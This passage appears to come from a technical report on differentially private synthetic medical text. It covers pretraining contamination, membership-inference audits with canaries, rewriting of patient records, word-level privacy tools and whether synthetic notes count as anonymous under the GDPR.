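| Nothing about the patients | ε covers the collection and all answers | ε covers all answers |
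| A copy of a note that reached its corpus independently of the hospital | ε covers what the hospital's use of the note adds, but the copy may surface in the collection | ε covers what the hospital's use adds, but the copy may surface in answers |
| The real notes, in private fine-tuning at ε₁ | The collection's total is ε + ε₁ | The collection keeps its ε, and the answers have ε + ε₁ |
| The real notes, in ordinary fine-tuning | No guarantee for the collection or anything made from it | The collection keeps its ε, but the answers have no guarantee |

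The hospital can end a leak through the answering model by replacing that model, because the collection is unaffected. Replacing the answering model won't remove a leak through the generator, because that leak is in the published text. A hospital that trusts only one model should therefore use that model as the generator.

### How much contamination improves the results

Contamination also affects how researchers judge private generators. If a model has already seen the "private" test data, its synthetic text may look good for reasons unrelated to the method. Sun and colleagues built SynBench partly to measure this.

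They assembled nine datasets with between 620 and 10,301 records each. Four are medical, including hospital discharge summaries and social media posts about drug side effects. Three contain financial news or tweets, and two contain legal texts. They compared private fine-tuning, Aug-PE, EPSVec and a privately trained diffusion model, which produces text by gradually removing noise, at ε from 0.5 to 4. They left out private prediction because, in a trial on about 5,000 of the drug posts, roughly 90% of tokens came from the private prompts and the privacy budget ran out too early.

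Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones, with generally poor results. Even without privacy, these classifiers rarely did as well as those trained on real records. With privacy, the best result covered 76% of the distance between simple guessing and training on real data. On the refugee cases, no private method did significantly better than always naming the most common outcome. No method was best throughout, and a larger ε often didn't improve the results.

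To estimate contamination, they searched for exact copies of the records in RedPajama, a public web corpus that stood in for the unpublished corpus of Llama, the model family behind most of the generators. They found 9.5% of the drug posts there, even though researchers have to sign an agreement to obtain those posts. Datasets with more overlap tended to produce better synthetic text, as measured by the MAUVE similarity score. The rank correlation was 0.76 (p = 0.04), where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Attacks also tended to work better on these datasets.

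A correlation over so few datasets can have other causes. Short, ordinary posts may be both easier to imitate and more common on the web. So Sun and colleagues ran a controlled test with OLMo-2, a model whose developers published its training corpora. They used sentences from cancer research abstracts, 58% of which appeared in those corpora. They built private datasets of 4,000 sentences from these, raising the share that OLMo-2 had already seen from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. With three repetitions, they fine-tuned 303 generators, all at ε = 4.

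Classifier scores run from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a classifier trained on the real sentences. As the share of sentences OLMo-2 had already seen rose from none to all, the score rose from 39–44% to 43–45%, a gain of 1.3 to 3.4 points depending on the classifier and the way of averaging. Chance is unlikely to explain the gains (p ≤ 0.002 for each comparison). The largest gain is the least certain because its classifier failed completely in 162 of 909 runs, which the analysis left out, but the gain was still significant when those runs were counted as zeros. The researchers couldn't randomly assign which sentences OLMo-2 had seen. Most of those it had seen came from a collection of research papers, which may differ from the other papers in ways that make their sentences easier to learn from.

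Exact copies therefore seem to help, but only by a few points in this test. With OLMo-2, contamination also did not predict which datasets gave useful synthetic records. At ε = 2, the two datasets with the most overlap barely beat the simplest guess.

Whether the model has seen similar text may matter more than whether it has seen copies of the records. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini make this case with images in *Position* (2022). On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pre-trained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. But ImageNet also consists of web images, so most of the learning had already happened before the private step. The gain may not carry over to data that is rare on the web. They cite a web-trained model that scored 59.6% on a set of medical images, barely above guessing.

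Tramèr and colleagues call the two possibilities Transfermania, where public data resembles the sensitive tasks people care about, and Privacyland, where it doesn't. They later noted one encouraging result on chest X-rays, though it had no comparison with training from scratch. In SynBench's tests on text, by contrast, quality fell further on data that was less like the pre-training corpus. A hospital whose notes are full of local abbreviations should expect worse results than a benchmark of film reviews suggests. Tests on invented facts, such as Mori and colleagues' made-up diseases and the Geminon creatures, avoid both problems.

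### Can contamination push a leak past the bound?

Sun and colleagues also attacked the synthetic collections and in some cases measured more leakage than ε allows. They suggest that the model's exposure to the records during pre-training might explain the excess.

Their attack targets unusual records, which are probably the hardest to hide. They drew 100 private subsets of each dataset, each with a 50% chance of including a target, and had the generator write a synthetic collection from each subset. The attacker sees only the collection, trains a simple model of word sequences on it, and checks whether that model gives the target a higher probability than four reference models do on average.

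Under differential privacy, any such attack that wrongly flags a share α of the absent records can correctly flag at most e^ε · α + δ of the present ones. At ε = 0.5, an attack that wrongly flags 10% of the absent records can correctly flag at most about 16% of the present ones. Similarly, an attack that flags 89% of the absent records must miss at least 6.7% of the present ones.

At ε = 0.5, the measured curve for Aug-PE rose above the limit on three datasets, each time over a narrow range of false alarm rates. The curve for private fine-tuning rose above it on two datasets, at false alarm rates above 80%. The limit follows from the inequality with a fixed w, and in this experiment the same pre-trained model wrote the collections with the target and those without it. If that model had memorised the target from the web, it had done so in both cases. Contamination can bring an attack closer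 to the limit, because private training may strengthen an existing trace of the target, but it can't take the attack past it.

Sampling error is a more likely cause. Each run scored about 50 present and 50 absent records. In a stricter check, Sun and colleagues did 50 runs per setting and counted an excess only if the middle 95% of the runs lay entirely above the guaranteed ε. Five of the 32 combinations of dataset, method and ε still showed an excess. Four did so only at the extremes of the curve, where the estimate rests on about five records per run. The fifth exceeded ε = 0.5 by about 0.1 at a false-alarm rate of 89%. At that rate, ε = 0.5 corresponds to missing 3.3 of the 50 present records, and the estimated ε corresponds to missing 3.0. A single run that misses one record gives an estimated ε of 1.7, so averages of such estimates come out too high. The runs also aren't independent,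 because they all draw on the same pool of about 150 records.

Other results look just as noisy. On the drug posts, the attack's overall score (0.5 is guessing) was 0.39 at ε = 4 and 0.58 at ε = 0.5. The weaker guarantee, ε = 4, appeared to protect better, with a score worse than guessing. Both scores are within the limits, since even ε = 0.5 allows a score of up to 0.62.

If the excess is real, the program's true ε must be higher than the stated one, and the likely cause is a fault in the program or its accounting. Sun and colleagues found and worked around one fault in the published code for Aug-PE, which computed a distance of zero for most records when it ran on a graphics processor. They also changed the software for private fine-tuning so that the noise had the same number format as the gradients, and that change is worth checking separately.

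Their use of EPSVec also included steps that the privacy accounting left out, one of which they acknowledge. They chose the strength of the steering vector with a classifier trained on the real records. They also generated exactly as many records of each class as the real data contained, without adding noise to the counts, and on one dataset they shuffled the real records' labels and attached them to the synthetic notes. These steps can't explain the excess for the other two methods, but a hospital that followed the same procedure would publish facts that its ε doesn't cover.

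Sun and colleagues propose doing more runs and testing with canaries, which are invented records planted in the private data. A canary can't have been in the pre-training corpus, so if one leaked more than the limit allows, the only explanations would be chance or a fault in the private step.

### Should anyone call such a system private?

Tramèr and colleagues accept the mathematics and call the meaning of the guarantee "rigorous and precise", but they object to describing the resulting models as privacy-preserving.

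Their main example is a real man, Peter W. Years ago he put his phone number in a report to the government, and the report ended up on the web. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, memorised the number. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the model as private. Peter types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully tell him that his number wasn't in the data it had promised to protect, but that probably wouldn't satisfy him.

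People also put text on the web by accident, or without the knowledge of those it concerns. GPT-2's corpus included a log of several thousand chat messages on political and social topics, whose writers probably didn't know they were being recorded. In another reported case, a programmer accidentally published the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, a coding assistant memorised it, and another user was able to withdraw money from the wallet.

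Tramèr and colleagues argue that the harm can't be blamed only on whoever published the information, because a model can spread it much further. They compare this to collecting someone's scattered personal details and posting them in one convenient place, which does harm even if each detail was already public. Their argument is moral and leaves legal liability aside. They also doubt that developers could solve the problem by explaining the guarantee better, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy when all the data has the same protection. They fear that one embarrassing leak from a "private" model would damage trust in properly protected uses, such as the census.

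The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A guarantee that is conditional on the pre-trained model is sound, and a hospital can state it without misleading anyone. It could tell patients that using their notes adds at most a stated amount to what others can learn about them, and that a company trained the language model on web pages and the model may repeat their contents. "Our assistant is private" omits the risk from the web pages, and most patients would understand it to cover everything the assistant reveals about them.

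The objection is weaker when the answering model is publicly available, because anyone can already ask it about Peter W. without the hospital's help. But it is stronger for a hospital than for most companies. If a hospital says its assistant draws on its notes, and the assistant names Mrs Hall's illness, people will assume the information comes from her file. That would give the claim more weight, even if it came from an old rumour on a forum.

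### Choosing what the model reads first

Tramèr and colleagues suggest pre-training on text that carries little risk, such as Wikipedia, or on text whose owners have agreed to this use. But much of the benefit of pre-training comes from the size of uncurated web collections.

Developers can make better use of a smaller supply of public data by choosing data that suits the private task. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) tests DP-MixMin, which chooses a mixture of public sources for pre-training before private fine-tuning. The sources were 16 parts of the Common Pile, a large collection of openly licensed text. With a small GPT-2 model and web pages about mathematics as the private data, the chosen mixture gave about 13% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than an equal mixture at ε = 1. Because the choice of mixture uses the private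 data, the pre-trained weights depend on the private records, but only through a differentially private choice. The developer can therefore add the privacy loss from that choice to the privacy loss from fine-tuning.

An open licence settles copyright questions but doesn't show that the people mentioned in a text agreed to anything. A corpus of openly licensed text could well include government reports like the one with Peter W.'s phone number.

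The more thorough remedy is to pre-train with differential privacy, which gives the model the ε₀ that ordinary models lack. Google did this with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that *VaultGemma* (2025) describes as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. The paper warns that private fine-tuning alone can create "a false sense of security", because it can't erase what the model memorised earlier. Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as an ordinary Gemma model, using DP-SGD for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 text sequences each. Such large batches spread the noise over many examples.

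The resulting model has a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. To look for memorised text, the developers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It produced no exact or approximate copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested produced some.

Two details limit what this means for Mrs Hall. First, the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. The discharge summaries that Sun and colleagues took from MIMIC average about 2,700 tokens, so one of them would fill at least three sequences. For three sequences, the group conversion gives ε = 6 for the whole summary. If the hospital then used its own copy of that summary to write synthetic notes at ε = 1, the total would be at least 7. The developers also included some documents more than once, up to seven times in the worst case, and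 each copy counts as a separate unit. A one-page note that appears seven times has a guarantee of only ε = 14, with δ ≈ 0.0001. Second, the developers reused an existing vocabulary of word pieces that they describe as non-private. The guarantee doesn't cover how that vocabulary was made, although a list of 256,000 short fragments probably reveals little.

Private pre-training also costs a great deal of ability. The developers compared VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with the largest version of GPT-2:

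| Test | VaultGemma | Ordinary Gemma 3, same size | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the sensible end of a story (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The gap is widest for trivia, which depends most on recalling individual facts, and private fine-tuning lost facts in the same way on the Geminon records. A generator that recalls few medical facts seriously limits a hospital using private evolution, because the method uses the real notes only to select among notes the generator can write.

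The hospital can limit this handicap by using a different model for each job. It could fine-tune VaultGemma privately to generate the collection, so that the published records have a bound that includes the pre-training. It could then use a much stronger ordinary model to answer questions from the collection, and replace that model if it is found to repeat something about a patient. Ponomareva and colleagues advise anyone who builds such a system to understand every component of the generating model, because a gap in one can weaken the guarantee for the whole.

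## What have attackers learned from synthetic text?

If the hospital fine-tunes a language model on its notes without adding noise and publishes only synthetic notes written by the model, no theorem limits what those synthetic notes reveal about the real ones. The hospital can only estimate the risk by attacking the synthetic notes.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much synthetic text reveals about the data used to train the model that wrote it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and separately on 120,000 news articles. Each fine-tuned model then wrote as many synthetic texts as there were originals. The synthetic reviews were almost as useful as real ones for training a classifier. A classifier trained on them judged real reviews correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with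 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

Before the fine-tuning, the researchers made 1,000 canaries and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to plant it in the training data twelve times or leave it out. The attacker saw only the synthetic text and had to work out which canaries the model had trained on. The most successful attack was the kind Sun and colleagues used in SynBench. It estimated the probability of a canary's wording from how often each word followed another in the synthetic text, and compared this with four reference models, two trained with that canary and two without.

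In tests by Meeus and colleagues, the attack scored 0.71 on reviews and 0.66 on news, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their detailed results include slightly higher scores, 0.74 and 0.68, for canaries taken from ordinary reviews and articles. When the attack was set to wrongly flag 1% of absent canaries, it detected about 10% of those planted among the reviews.

An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model directly scored between 0.91 and 0.999. A canary had to appear at least eight times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model. Sixteen copies made it about as easy to detect from the text as two copies did from the model, or sometimes just one copy at low false alarm rates. Keeping the model secret therefore greatly reduces the leak but doesn't stop it.

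The leak would be hard to find by reading. A 50-word canary contains 49 pairs of neighbouring words. On average, 29.6 of these pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews if the model had trained on the canary, and 28.0 if it hadn't. Runs of eight words from a canary almost never appeared in either case. Even if a privacy officer searched the hospital's synthetic notes for copied passages and found nothing, an attacker with a table of word pairs would still do better than chance at guessing whether the model had trained on a particular note.

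### Which canaries leave a trace

People who test a model for memorisation usually plant strange text, such as random strings, as "canaries", because a model has to memorise such text to predict it. Meeus and colleagues found that stranger canaries were easier to detect with access to the model, but that very strange ones were close to undetectable in the synthetic text. The model had memorised them, but a prompt for a film review never led it to write anything like them.

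A canary that starts like an ordinary review and ends oddly solves both problems. The ordinary beginning resembles what the model already writes, so the model sometimes begins a text the same way, and the odd ending is what it had to memorise. On the reviews, canaries with 30 ordinary words followed by 20 odd ones scored 0.76, compared with 0.67 for wholly odd canaries and 0.74 for wholly ordinary ones. With about 500 canaries on each side, the sampling error is roughly 0.016, so the advantage over odd canaries is clear, but the advantage over ordinary ones could be chance. On the news articles the pattern was less regular, and the best mixed canaries scored 0.72.

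A real patient's note looks more like the mixed canary than like a random string, because most of it is routine but it also mentions something unusual.

The attacker in these tests knew the training procedure, the prompts, the generation settings and every private record except the canaries, and could use this knowledge to train reference models. Few real attackers know that much. Twelve identical copies also make a canary easier to detect, although a patient whose history is repeated in a dozen notes is in a similar position.

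### Rewritten medical records

Instead of training a generator, a hospital may ask a language model to rewrite its notes one at a time. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared two rewriting prompts with other protections. They added 100 canary patients, each taking an invented drug such as "Mabsartinib", to 5,000 artificial patient records. Some canaries appeared once and others up to 64 times. The plain prompt was to paraphrase the record and keep every medical fact. The privacy-aware prompt was to replace anything rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible fiction.

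They fine-tuned two language models on each version of the records. To test for leaks, they gave each fine-tuned model a canary's original record up to the invented drug's name and had it rank the true name against 6,300 other invented names. The table shows how often the true name ranked first.

| Treatment of the records | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning on the records | 0% | 0% |
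| Fine-tuning on the original records | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing names, addresses and similar identifiers | 87% | 68% |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD at ε = 8 | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing did almost nothing, because the scrubbing program left in the invented drug, which isn't a name or an address. Rewriting helped much more, especially with the stronger model.

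To measure capability, Zhao and colleagues tested how well the fine-tuned models predicted unseen patient records and the last drug on a patient's list. Fine-tuning on the original records worked best, and DP-SGD did worse than most of the other methods. Privacy-aware rewriting did only slightly worse than the originals. They consider it the best compromise but state that it has no formal privacy guarantee.

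After privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5, the fine-tuned model was no more likely to produce a typical canary's drug than if it had never seen the records. But the average hides the most exposed patients. Among the 20 canaries that appeared 16 times, the model produced one canary's drug 0.5% of the time, while the next most exposed drug came up about once in 100 billion tries. GPT-5.5 rewrote each copy separately, so each of these drugs had 16 chances to survive the rewriting.

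These figures also measure only what leaked into a model trained on the rewritten notes. The hospital's assistant would search the notes and paste the text itself into a prompt, so the figures are the wrong measure for it. In one example that Zhao and colleagues print, the plain rewrite by GPT-5.5 kept the patient's full name, date of birth, address and social security number along with the invented drug. Anyone could read these in the text, even though a model trained on such rewrites seldom repeated the drug.

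For the same patient, the privacy-aware rewrite changed the name, address, age and social security number and left out the drug. Of the 29 items on her problem list, it dropped respiratory distress, changed bypass surgery to a less invasive procedure, and kept the other 27, some in vaguer words, including a miscarriage, heart disease and a criminal record. Someone who knew four or five of these about a real woman could probably pick out her note, much as Sweeney did with a voter roll. The changed surgery may be harmless when the text is used to train a model, but a doctor who asks the assistant about patients with bypass surgery would get a wrong answer.

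Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed SAGE, a rewriting method for this kind of assistant, in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*. SAGE extracts the key attributes of the original text and generates new text from them. Language-model agents then revise the new text over several rounds to make it more private, and the assistant searches only the revised version. Zeng and colleagues report answers about as good as those from the original data and a large reduction in privacy risk. Their evidence for the reduction is experimental, so it covers only the attacks they tried.

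### What a passed test is worth

A successful attack proves that text leaks, but a failed one shows only that this attacker found nothing with this method. In Meeus and colleagues' results, an attack that looked for synthetic reviews resembling each canary scored about 0.6 on the ordinary canaries, while one that counted word pairs in the same reviews scored 0.74. A tester who tried only the first method would have reported a much smaller leak.

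A hospital can shut down a leaky assistant, but it can't recall text that people have downloaded. Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, describe two older releases that had this problem. In 2006 AOL published search logs that it believed were anonymous, and journalists linked some of the logs to real people within days. The next year, researchers matched "anonymised" Netflix film ratings with public data and recovered people's viewing histories. Rewritten notes that resist every attack known in 2026 will still be on people's disks when better attacks arrive, and nothing limits how much those attacks may find.

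If the collection is differentially private, better attacks can get closer to the bound but can't exceed it. The hospital can decide before the release whether it would accept the worst case that ε allows.

### An audit beside a guarantee

An attack is still useful when there is a guarantee, because it can reveal that the program doesn't keep its promise. Researchers call this an *audit*. They run the mechanism with and without certain canaries and measure how well an attack tells the difference. The limit on attacks from the SynBench tests, t ≤ e^ε · f + δ, where the attack flags a share t of the planted canaries and f of the absent ones, then gives

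ε ≥ ln((t − δ) / f)

The true ε lies between the lower bound from the audit and the upper bound from the privacy proof.

The attack on the synthetic reviews flagged 10.4% of the planted canaries and 1% of the absent ones, which gives a lower bound on ε of ln(10.4), or about 2.3. But that 1% is only five of 500 absent canaries, and allowing for sampling error reduces the bound to about 1.2. The bound also covers twelve copies of a canary together, because the experimenters added or removed all twelve at once. The attack on the model itself caught 97% of one type of canary at the same false alarm rate, which gives 4.6. The fine-tuning added no noise, so no finite upper bound is known for it, though a careless reader might find both audits' figures reassuring.

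The number of canaries also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. Suppose an attack correctly sorts all 500 planted and 500 absent canaries. At 95% confidence, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and so could the rate at which it misses planted canaries. The audit can therefore show only that ε is at least ln(99.4/0.6), or about 5.1, even if the program publishes every record in full.

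If the hospital's accounting gives ε = 4 and an audit gives 1.2, the two are consistent. The gap may come from a weak attack, a proof that overstates the privacy loss, or both. An audit result of 6 would mean a fault in the program or the accounting, unless it was a statistical fluke, as the small excesses in SynBench's attack curves may have been. Audits are worth running because even well-scrutinised privacy software has contained subtle bugs, as Ganev and De Cristofaro note.

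A low audit result is also not a good reason for the hospital to report a smaller ε. To get close to the proven bound, auditors often have to train a model on just two or three records plus one very unusual target, and give the attacker full access to the model. Some researchers conclude that differential privacy exaggerates realistic risks. That may be true for most attackers, but the proven bound is the only figure that covers attacks nobody has tried.

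With DP-SGD at ε = 8, an attacker who starts out 50% confident in a guess could in principle become 99.97% confident. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, though, the fine-tuned models ranked the invented drugs hardly better than models that had never seen the records.

The hospital can audit its program on public medical text, which would expose a programming error without using any of its privacy budget. If it plants canaries among the real notes instead, it has to record the audit in its ledger, because the result depends on those notes. It should also keep the audited collection out of the assistant, so that doctors don't get answers about invented patients.

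### Secrets that several records share

A guarantee for single records is weaker for a fact that several records share, as in the audit of twelve copies. By Dwork and Roth's conversion for groups, a fact shared by k records has a guarantee of only kε. Making the patient the privacy unit solves this for someone with a dozen notes, but not for relatives whose records share a fact.

Suppose Mrs Hall's mother had Huntington's disease, which is hereditary. Mrs Hall, her two brothers and her two children are patients at the hospital, and each of their files mentions the family history. If the unit of privacy is the patient and ε = 1, the guarantee for a fact that all five files share is ε = 5. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the disease runs in the family could become 99.3% sure, compared with 73% for a fact in only one file. The δ also grows, from 0.00001 for one patient to about 0.003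 for all five.

Repetition also increases measured leaks when there is no noise. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the original records, the model produced a drug with one copy in about 1 of 37,000 tries and a drug with 64 copies in 69% of tries. With DP-SGD, even the drugs with 64 copies stayed about as improbable as without any fine-tuning, although the formal bound for 64 copies at ε = 8 each is ε = 512, which is too weak to protect anyone. The noise can thus hide a repeated secret in practice without a meaningful guarantee, but the hospital can't count on that.

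No setting can remove the problem entirely, because a private generator is supposed to learn what many records share. DP-SynRAG starts to reproduce a disease reliably when about 60 notes mention it. Its program cannot distinguish 60 strangers' notes reporting the same reaction to a drug, which would be a finding, from 60 notes about one well-known local family, which would breach that family's privacy if reproduced.

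The hospital could use the household as its privacy unit, but it would then need to know who is related to whom, which its files may not record, and add more noise to hide a whole household's influence. An easier step is to remove relatives' names and histories from the notes before the program reads them, using a fixed rule applied to each note separately. To the extent that the rule works, each note then mentions only its own patient.

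### Text protected one word at a time

Some tools offer differentially private text without combining any records. They replace each word in a document with one chosen at random, favouring words of similar meaning. Their ε usually applies to a single word, and under composition the values for all the words add up. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues tested four such tools in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025). The restaurant and shop reviews in their tests averaged about 209 words, so ε = 1 per word came to about 208 for a whole review. At that value, differential privacy allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of about 10^90 between one original review and another.

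Even the guarantee for a single word is weaker than it looks, because these tools use a relaxed definition that multiplies ε by the distance between two words' meanings. After replacement, "diabetes" may be hard to tell from "asthma" but much easier to tell from "holiday". The tools also replace words one for one, so the protected text has as many words as the original.

Protected text keeps some of the original words and replaces others with near-synonyms, and both give an attacker many clues to the original. Meisenbacher and colleagues showed a language model three protected texts with their originals, then asked it to restore others. They assumed the attacker knew which tool and which ε the owner had used. The restored texts were almost always closer in meaning to the originals than the protected texts were. For reviews protected by one tool at its strictest setting, GPT-4o mini raised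 the similarity from 0.42 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

It is less clear whether restoration helps an attacker identify the author. The researchers trained classifiers to guess which of 28 Enron employees had written an email. The classifiers were right 38% of the time on the original emails, 12% after one tool had protected them and 23% after GPT-4o mini had restored them. On the reviews, restoration could have the opposite effect. Under strict protection, an attacker trained on protected reviews picked the right author from ten people 73.5% of the time, but the same approach worked only 25.6% of the time on restored reviews. The language model probably replaced the author's style with its own.

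Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that the owner of the text run the restoration before releasing it. By the post-processing theorem, this can't weaken the guarantee if the language model sees only the protected text. Their model also sees a few original texts as examples, so the owner would have to use public text for those. The restoration doesn't strengthen the guarantee either, which is still about 208.

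The attack doesn't contradict the post-processing theorem. Restoring a text from its protected version uses up no privacy budget, but ε = 208 guaranteed almost no privacy to begin with. The language models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and anyone who has the protected texts can repeat the attack with a better model. A hospital that buys a tool advertised as differentially private should ask whether its ε applies to a word, a note or a patient.

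### Why similarity is a poor test of privacy

Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading synthetic data vendors add no noise and rely only on checking their output for records that look too much like real ones. These checks were developed for tables, where distance between records is easy to compute, but the same reasoning applies to notes represented as embeddings.

The tester first sets aside some real records that the generator won't see. The synthetic data passes if it is no closer to the training records than these held-out records are. The tester usually measures the share of exact copies, the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, and that distance divided by the distance to the second-nearest training record. The last measurement is meant to catch copies of unusual people. For the distances, the tester typically compares the 5th percentile,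 the value that the closest 5% of records fall below.

Ganev and De Cristofaro give two examples that pass all three tests and are plainly not private. In the first, the synthetic data is an exact copy of the held-out records, so it can't be closer to the training records than they are. The hospital would have published the files of half its patients, even though the data passed the tests.

In the second case, the synthetic data contains slightly altered copies of three unusual patients from the training data, along with 70 identical records of an average person. The altered copies pass the first check because they aren't exact. They make up 3 of the 73 records, or 4.1%, so the 5th percentile doesn't reflect them, even though these three patients are the most at risk.

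Treating similarity as evidence of a privacy leak can also raise false alarms. Mustaquim and colleagues propose an attack that draws many records from a generator, groups similar ones, and picks the most central record in each group. They count the attack as successful when such a record lies close to some real one, and report that it works even on generators trained with differential privacy. But if thousands of patients are in their seventies with high blood pressure, an accurate generator will produce many such records, and each will be close to a real patient's, whether or not any particular patient was in the data. The attacker also can't measure these distances without the real records.

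A better test is to check whether the output changes when a person's record is removed, as the audit does. The hospital would still have to run the whole generator many times, because it can't tell from a single collection of notes how likely that collection was.

### Is the text anonymous in law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, which is information that doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. If a hospital's synthetic notes counted as anonymous, it could share them much more freely. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that the regulation does cover generating the notes, because the generator has to process real patients' data. Whether the notes themselves are anonymous is an open question.

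In its 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that data with codes in place of names can stop being personal for a recipient, as Wery (2025) reports in *Pseudonymisation*. The court held that the organisation that collected the data must still tell people who the recipients will be, because it could identify those people at the time of collection.

The court's 2024 ruling in *OC v Commission* matters more for text on the open web. It concerned a press release whose likely readers included investigative journalists, who are more skilled at research than the average person. The court took the journalists' point of view when it judged whether the text contained personal data. If the hospital publishes its synthetic notes, it will therefore have to consider skilled and motivated readers. If a research institute receives the notes under contract and works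 independently, the assessment would consider the institute's own means of identifying patients instead.

The European Commission proposed writing a version of this principle into the GDPR. The EU's joint body of data protection authorities and its supervisor for EU institutions (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) strongly urged lawmakers not to change the definition of personal data, because they thought the proposal would narrow it beyond the court's rulings. In May 2026 a compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the proposal, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The reform was still before the Council in June.

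The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for consultation in July 2026, set out its reading of the current law. They propose three criteria, No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Roughly, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it with other data about that person, or infer something reliable enough to treat the person differently. Data that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous. If it fails one, the holder has to look further, and the data may still turn out to be anonymous. An organisation can assess each recipient's means of identifying people separately, or use a simpler, stricter approach that ignores differences between recipients.

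Calling a record synthetic doesn't determine whether it passes this test. A companion draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), recommends replacing real data with synthetic data as one way to use less personal data, and lists anonymising as a separate option. Zhao and colleagues' plain rewrites contain a name and social security number, so they would fail if the patients were real. Their privacy-aware rewrites would need a careful check for linkage because they keep much of a patient's problem list.

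In October 2026, Hennis reported in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that Italy had fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that wasn't anonymous.

Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that differential privacy, properly applied, can reduce all three risks enough for a model and its synthetic data to count as anonymous. They match each risk to an attack, for instance linkage to membership inference, and cite experiments in which noise weakened these attacks. For inference, they count only the extra information that comes from including a person's data, which is also what ε limits. They exclude general findings, such as a drug's usual side effects. Regulators may not accept that reading, since information can relate to a person through its effect on them as well as its content.

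Family history is a problem here as well. In *It's all 'relative'*, an article on the draft guidelines, Chatzitheodorou points out that even if a person's relatives can't access a genetic dataset, their own genetic information could still be used to identify that person. A hospital that calculated ε per patient would have to explain why five related patients still can't be identified.

No regulator or research consensus has fixed an ε below which data counts as anonymous. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, many real deployments use an ε between 1 and 20. At 1, an attacker who is 50% sure that a person's record was used can become up to 73% sure, and at 20 the attacker can become nearly certain. Two hospitals could therefore both truthfully describe their notes as differentially private, but one could have a much stronger case that its notes are anonymous.
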